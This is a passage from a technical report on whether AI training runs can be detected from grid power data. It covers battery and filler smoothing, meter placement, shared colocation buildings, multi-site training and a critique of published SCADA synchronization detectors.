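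The prototype used 19% less energy than filler software in a test on an old server with two GPUs, partly because the filler needed a warm-up period. Its parts cost about $3,500, or $0.35 per watt. At that rate, equipping a GB200 rack would add less than 1.25% to the rack's estimated price of $3.7 million. A battery-ageing model predicts a life of about 10 to 60 years, depending on the workload, because normal smoothing uses less than 1% of the battery's capacity. These figures come from a small laboratory system, and a production unit would need to handle more than ten times the power.

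### Batteries at the site

One large battery near the grid connection could smooth the load of the whole site. *EasyRider* argues that such a battery leaves the power swings inside the building, requires the operator to buy capacity early and creates a single point of failure. The paper promotes a competing design, but its first objection holds for any battery installed upstream of the racks.

A site battery has an advantage during longer pauses. If the 20,000 GPUs stop for a one-minute checkpoint, a battery that keeps the grid's supply at its previous average must absorb 420 W × 60 seconds for each GPU, or about 140 kilowatt-hours in total. An hour-long stop would require 8.4 megawatt-hours. Grid batteries of that size are common, so the operator's willingness to keep capacity empty for rare events is more likely to be the limit than the technology.

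A battery's location determines what each meter records. If the battery sits between the grid and the building, a meter on the building side would still show the full cycle, while a meter on the grid side would show the smoothed load. If the storage is inside the racks, both meters would show a smoothed load. Filler software and power floors change the GPU's power draw, so even a sensor at the chip would record a smaller swing.

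### What a utility meter still records

A site can meet a 10 MW limit and still show its training cycle. Suppose a 100 MW site reduces its swing from 40 MW to 8 MW. It now complies with ERCOT's proposal, but its power still moves by 8% of its rating in every iteration, which a phasor measurement unit would easily record. The 12 MW swing of the 20,000 GPUs would need only a one-third reduction to reach 8 MW.

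Even a much smaller cycle can stand out, because the detector that Kimpson and colleagues simulated compares the signal at each frequency with the signal at neighbouring frequencies. A rack battery weakens the training line and the random variation in GPU power near it by almost the same factor, so the line remains about as prominent until variation from cooling equipment, or the meter's own noise, exceeds what is left of it. Filler software could disguise the pattern more effectively, even when the operator doesn't intend it to, because it fills the regular pauses but leaves the random variation of the computing phase in place.

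Some methods remove slower events less completely than others. An *EasyRider* battery adjusts to a new power level over about 30 seconds. If all 20,000 GPUs paused for two seconds, grid power would fall by about 2.2 MW instead of 12 MW. During a one-minute checkpoint, it would gradually fall by almost the full 12 MW, and SCADA would still show the dip.

NVIDIA's controls produce a different load shape. When a job starts, they raise the GPUs' power limit in steps that the grid can follow. When the work stops, the GPUs keep drawing constant power in case it resumes, then reduce it gradually. A short interruption could disappear from the grid's records. A long run would appear as a slow rise, a plateau and a slow fall.

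Filler and floors can make a site's load flatter than almost any other customer's, which may itself look unusual. But a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine can also draw nearly constant power, and a flat load has no iteration frequency to distinguish training from them. Storage hardly changes the readings of a 15-minute billing meter, while ideal filler would raise the GPUs' recorded energy by 35% in the example above.

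### How widely operators use smoothing

There are no public figures on how many training sites smooth their load, so the share that still has a strong cycle is unknown. In June 2025, Bizo described the tools for containing the swings as limited. Operators could lower power caps, turn off energy-saving modes to raise the minimum load, or install larger backup power systems with more capacitance.

More smoothing options have since become available. NVIDIA announced the GB300's power supplies in July 2025 and said they would also come to GB200 racks. Oracle says it has adopted several smoothing methods, including its own filler software, but does not say on how many GPUs. Sales of newer racks would not show how many GPUs use smoothing either, because operators choose the floor and ramp settings.

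Smoothing was not universal in April 2026, when Zhang and Rose's slides still listed persistent, repetitive variation as a key characteristic of large computing loads. Older clusters may keep their cycles longest, since H100s lack the power floors that NVIDIA introduced with the GB200 and would need software or added storage instead. New rules may not apply to these clusters, because the Texas requirements approved in July exempt sites that were already drawing power by 14 November 2025, unless they later make certain modifications. If ERCOT's limit on swings included a similar exemption, some of the strongest training cycles could remain on the grid for years.

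## Is the pattern still visible when a run shares a meter or spans several sites?

One tenant's training run can remain visible at a shared building's meter if its cycle is steady and the other tenants' loads vary little at similar frequencies. A run spread over several sites produces a smaller cycle at each one, and whether those cycles match depends on how often the sites exchange results. Most of the evidence comes from calculations and simulations, because no known public recording covers a colocation site with a confirmed training tenant at several readings a second.

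### A 2 MW cluster in a 20 MW building

In a hypothetical example, a colocation site draws 20 MW, including 2 MW for one tenant's training cluster. The cluster's power rises and falls smoothly by 0.6 MW once a second, which is 30% of its own load but only 3% of the site's. The other tenants' loads vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.2 MW between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, the range in which Kimpson and colleagues look for signs of training.

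In a plot of the site's power over time, the cycle and the noise would look about equally large, since their standard deviations are 0.21 MW and 0.2 MW. A spectrum can separate them because the noise is spread across frequencies and the cycle is not. A 16-second record has frequency bins 0.0625 Hz wide, so the range contains about 22 of them. The noise has a variance of 0.2² = 0.04 MW², or about 0.0018 MW² per bin. The cycle has a variance of 0.3² ÷ 2 = 0.045 MW², nearly all of it in one bin if the frequency is steady. In that bin, the cycle's variance is about 25 times that of the noise.

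For a 16-second spectrum over this range, the ratio is 2.8 × (swing ÷ noise)², with noise measured as a standard deviation. Doubling the noise or halving the cluster's size cuts the ratio to a quarter of its value.

| Cluster | Swing | Ratio at 0.1 MW noise | At 0.2 MW | At 0.4 MW | At 1 MW |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 MW | 0.6 MW | 100 | 25 | 6.3 | 1.0 |
| 1 MW | 0.3 MW | 25 | 6.3 | 1.6 | 0.25 |
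| 0.5 MW | 0.15 MW | 6.3 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.06 |

A ratio of 25 is unmistakable, but 6.3 is less clear, because noise alone would produce a peak that high in about 4% of 16-second records. A longer recording makes weak lines easier to detect. Five minutes contain about 19 separate 16-second records, and averaging their spectra reduces the random variation of the noise to about 23% of its mean. A line only as strong as the noise would double the power in its bin and stand out by more than four standard deviations.

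That gain requires the line to stay within one frequency bin. In Ko and Zhu's model, a 1 Hz line is about as wide as one bin, so roughly half of its power falls into neighbouring bins and the ratio drops from 25 to about 12.

Kimpson and colleagues simulated a similar dilution by reducing the main run's share of the AI load from 90% to 20%. Their detector still reported training in every record, but smaller training and fine-tuning jobs made up the rest of the load, and the detector may have picked up their spectral lines instead. In another simulation, they mixed a run with an equal load of unrelated work, and all three of their classifiers recognised the run. The cluster in the 20 MW building has a smaller share of the load than the run had in either simulation.

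### How noisy is a real building?

The 0.2 MW noise level is an assumption, and little data is available to check it. The readings from Koksal and colleagues are too far apart in time to show variation near 1 Hz, and *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* reports that most load studies use synthetic profiles or profiles derived from the computers' own sensors.

*From Servers to Sites* simulated the power used by AI serving, and its results allow a rough estimate. One server's power had a standard deviation of 58% of its average, while the whole site's was 13%, mostly from the daily rise and fall in demand. If the other 18 MW in the example came from 1,800 such servers, each averaging 10 kW and varying independently, their total would have a standard deviation of 0.58 × 10 kW × √1,800, or about 0.25 MW. Some of this variation happens over minutes or hours, so less than 0.25 MW would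 fall between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. The assumed 0.2 MW is therefore reasonable for a building full of independent servers, though cooling equipment, or one job that controls hundreds of servers, could add more.

Real noise may also have peaks. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* found a regular pattern with a period of about 0.75 seconds (1.3 Hz) in recordings of AI serving. Unsynchronized servers with this pattern would raise the noise around 1.3 Hz and could hide a training line there. The training jobs in the same set of recordings repeated every 10–13 seconds, so their main lines would be near 0.1 Hz, which is below the detector's search range. Some weaker lines at multiples of that frequency would fall inside the range.

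A second training tenant complicates the spectrum further. If two clusters run at 0.90 and 0.95 Hz, a 16-second record is too short to separate them. Their cycles drift in and out of step every 20 seconds, so an analyst would see one line that grows and shrinks from record to record. Five minutes of data could separate the two if both frequencies were steady.

The simplest remedy is to measure closer to the tenant. Colocation owners often meter each tenant's supply for billing, and at that meter the 0.6 MW swing is not mixed with other tenants' loads. But the utility does not own those meters, and many may save only energy totals. A strong cycle can also stay visible when heavily mixed with other loads, as Mishra and colleagues found on the Virginia line that supplied several substations.

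### Slower patterns in a mixed site

Sharing also changes the load over minutes and hours, especially when different kinds of work use the same GPUs. In *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps*, Majumder, Yu and Xie (2026) simulated a data centre that handles both user requests and batch jobs, such as training, that can wait in a queue. They used records of 98,000 jobs from an MIT computing centre and 44 million requests to language models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. User requests got GPUs immediately, and batch jobs took whatever was left. Majumder and colleagues changed only the mix of work, keeping the number of GPUs and their overall use constant.

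Total power often varied less with a mix of serving and batch work than with either alone. For example, a site with 10 MW of GPUs might need 6 MW for serving by day and 3 MW at night. If enough batch jobs are waiting, they use the remaining 4 MW by day and 7 MW at night, and the total stays at 10 MW.

Mixing serving and batch jobs did not smooth short changes in power as well. When serving demand falls suddenly, a waiting job may need more GPUs than have become free, so power drops until the job can start. In the simulation, the typical change in power over 15 minutes remained high at mixed sites. When the GPUs were busy, it was higher at some mixes than with either kind of work alone. Batch jobs that saved checkpoints more often could pause and resume more easily, so they filled the gaps better.

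In a utility's billing data, steady power and sudden drops are therefore weaker evidence of a training run at a mixed site. The site can draw nearly constant power day and night without any single long run, and its ramps can resemble the stops and restarts of a training job. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (Chaudhary, Bera and colleagues, 2026) concludes that at sites with many training jobs, load varies over minutes and hours mainly because jobs start and finish. The restart of one 2 MW cluster at such a site would therefore look like any other change of jobs.

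The simulation by Majumder and colleagues uses one-minute steps and leaves out cooling and storage, so it doesn't show the iteration cycle. A training job that runs only on spare GPUs should still have that cycle while it runs. The cycle would disappear from the load whenever the GPUs returned to serving, so a detector would need to catch it between interruptions.

### When sites exchange results every iteration

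Developers may split a run between sites when no single grid connection can supply it. If the sites exchange gradients in every iteration, their loads all fluctuate at the same iteration frequency. Distance barely affects the timing because a signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through optical fibre, or half a per cent of a one-second cycle.

The amount of data matters more. At two bytes per parameter, the gradients of a model with 100 billion parameters take up 200 gigabytes. A link carrying one terabit per second would need 1.6 seconds to send them. If computing takes one second and none of the exchange overlaps with it, an iteration lasts 2.6 seconds and the GPUs at every site pause for more than half of it. The load would cycle at 0.38 Hz, slow enough for a meter that records one-second averages to capture most of the swing.

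Splitting a run across sites makes each site's swing smaller. The 20,000 GPUs from the earlier example swing by 12 MW in total. The table assumes that they are spread evenly over shared buildings, that each building has 0.2 MW of random variation between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, and that the cycle is a smooth wave.

| Number of sites | GPUs per site | Swing per site | Ratio at one site | Ratio after adding all sites' records |
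|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 2,000 | 1.2 MW | 100 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 400 | 0.24 MW | 4 | 200 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.12 MW | 1 | 100 |

By the square-root rule for independent loads, adding the records multiplies the ratio by the number of sites. An analyst who did not know which sites took part would also add noise from buildings that took no part in the run. The clocks must agree to within a small fraction of a second, which PMUs achieve with satellite timing. Someone would also have to collect the records from different utilities, since distant sites usually don't share one.

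Changes in speed also help link sites to the same run, because one slow GPU would shift the line's frequency at every site at the same moment. Machines at two factories might both run at 1 Hz, but they would be unlikely to slow down together repeatedly.

### When sites exchange results less often

Developers can avoid long pauses by letting each site train its own copy of the model for tens or hundreds of iterations before combining the copies. If a run sends its 200 gigabytes once every 100 iterations, the 1.6-second exchange adds an average of 0.016 seconds to each iteration. The copies diverge between exchanges, which can make learning less efficient.

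Inside each site, the GPUs still wait for one another in every iteration, so the fast power cycle remains. But the sites no longer wait for each other in every iteration, so their fast cycles can have different frequencies. If an iteration takes 1 second at site A and 1.03 seconds at site B, A finishes 100 iterations 3 seconds before B and waits. If the exchange takes 2 seconds, A pauses for 5 seconds in total and B for 2, and both start the next round 105 seconds after the last one began.

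| | Exchange every iteration | Exchange every 100 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Fast cycle | Same frequency at both sites | 1 Hz at A, 0.97 Hz at B |
| Shared slow cycle | None, apart from checkpoints and faults | A pause every 105 seconds |
| Adding the two sites' records | Strengthens the fast line | Leaves two separate fast lines |

The two fast cycles start each round in step because both sites resume together. After about 17 seconds they are in opposite phase, and after 34 seconds they are in step again. Over a whole round, the positive and negative correlations between them mostly cancel.

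When both sites pause together, a control room whose ordinary SCADA takes one momentary reading every four seconds would always catch site A's five-second pause but miss about half of site B's two-second pauses. Even so, dips that recur every 105 seconds at both sites for days would be a strong sign of a connection.

Developers can weaken this sign too by sending results in the background while the GPUs continue with the next iterations. If no site ever waits for another, the shared pause disappears. Only common start and end times, or a fault that stops every site, would then link the power records. A detector could still find training at each site, but a utility might mistake one large run for several smaller ones.

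### Looking for substations that move together

Grid operators have their own reason to look for linked sites, because loads that rise together require more reserve power. *Spatial Load Correlation in AI Data-Center-Dominated Power Systems* (2026) gives an example with ten sites. If each pair of loads has a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the total load is 3.7 times what it would be if the loads were independent.

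Engineers at Michigan State University have proposed a way to find such links in SCADA data recorded once per second. In *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues tested the method on a simulated grid with AI data centres at three substations, each drawing 200–250 MW.

The method subtracts each substation's average over the last 30 seconds, leaving the faster changes, and divides these by their usual size. It calculates how each pair of substations varied together over the latest 30 readings and arranges the results in a matrix. The matrix's three eigenvalues measure how much variation lies in each of three separate patterns of joint movement. The Synchronization Index is the largest eigenvalue divided by the sum of all three.

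If every pair of sites has the same load correlation ρ, the index is (1 + 2ρ) ÷ 3. Uncorrelated loads give 0.33, a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.67, and perfectly correlated loads give 1. In the simulation, the median during normal operation was 0.516 because the three sites also shared a 20-second cooling cycle.

The method keeps a running total because an alarm based on a single high value would be erratic. Every second it adds the index minus 0.566, without letting the total fall below zero, and it raises an alarm when the total exceeds 1. If the total starts at zero, an index that stays at 0.77, about the highest value in any simulated episode, would trigger the alarm in five seconds.

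The index separated synchronised from normal periods fairly well. A randomly chosen window from a synchronised episode had a higher index than a randomly chosen normal window about 85% of the time (area under the curve, 0.851). The alarm performed worse. It was on in 52% of the 102 episode windows (about 53) and 20.8% of the 668 normal ones (about 139), so only 28% of the windows with an alarm belonged to an episode. It detected 5 of the 13 episodes, and the eight it missed lasted 3–8 seconds.

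Even these results are hard to interpret, because the reference labels come from the same matrix as the index. Chaudhary and colleagues labelled a window as an episode if any pair of substations had a correlation above 0.6 or below −0.6. They argue that this isn't circular because the labels do not use the running total. But a higher correlation raises the index directly, so the AUC largely measures how well two summaries of the same matrix agree. They could have taken independent labels from the simulation, which set when each site entered its communication phase.

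The two summaries can also conflict. If two sites have a correlation of 0.61 and the third is unrelated to both, the window counts as an episode, but its index is only about 0.54, too low to raise the running total. A correlation of −0.61 gives the same label and index, although loads that move in opposite directions partly cancel and make the combined load steadier.

The model of training is also doubtful, because Chaudhary and colleagues describe the exchange of results as a power spike that typically lasts 10–30 seconds, whereas published traces show a drop. The same group's *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* also describes GPU power falling towards idle during the exchange. The direction of the change makes little difference to the index, because loads that fall together are as strongly correlated as loads that rise together.

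The duration is a more serious problem because the simulation runs at 0.3 iterations per second, so a whole iteration lasts about 3.3 seconds, too short to contain a 10-second exchange. In the hierarchical load model by Chaudhary and colleagues, the exchange takes about 0.55 seconds of a typical 3-second iteration, close to the 0.65 seconds they found in a measured trace. Pauses of 10–30 seconds would fit a checkpoint or an infrequent exchange between sites better than an ordinary iteration.

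Real SCADA data would make short cycles harder to compare. If one substation's clock is a second late, two identical smooth 3.3-second cycles have a correlation of about −0.3 instead of 1. For the 105-second cycle from the earlier example, the same error would reduce the correlation by less than 1%. The method may therefore work better for sites that rarely exchange results than for the case its inventors simulated.

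### How long an operator would have to watch

A companion study, *Real-Time Edge-based Detection of Correlated AI Data-Center Load Episodes* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), used the same three-site grid but avoided circular labels by taking its labels from the simulation's settings. In the correlated setting, the other two sites copied a reference site's phase at 45% of its phase changes. A small neural network classified the sites as linked or not from their three pairwise correlations.

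Longer observation raised the AUC from 0.71 with 3.2 seconds of data to 0.84 with 60 seconds. At 60 seconds the network was right 77% of the time, compared with 67% for always choosing the more common answer. A larger network given the raw power records reached 74.5% on the simulation run it was trained on but did no better than chance on new ones. It had memorised particular waveforms, and other detectors trained on only a few recordings could do the same.

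Chaudhary and colleagues derive a formula for how AUC increases with observation time, AUC = Φ(c√T), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, T is the time in seconds and c was about 0.14 in their simulation. The formula fits the results at 30 and 60 seconds well but gives only 0.60 at 3.2 seconds. It predicts that reaching an AUC of 0.99 would take about four and a half minutes. The required time rises steeply as the correlation between sites falls. That correlation averaged 0.43 in the test, and at 0.1 the same AUC would take about an hour and a half.

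A single run that exchanged results every iteration should have a correlation much closer to 1 and take less time to find, if the meters were fast enough. The companion study did not test this case because the simulator updated the loads only twice a second. The study also measured each data centre at its own connection, and Chaudhary and colleagues expect a weaker correlation further away, where several loads share a line.
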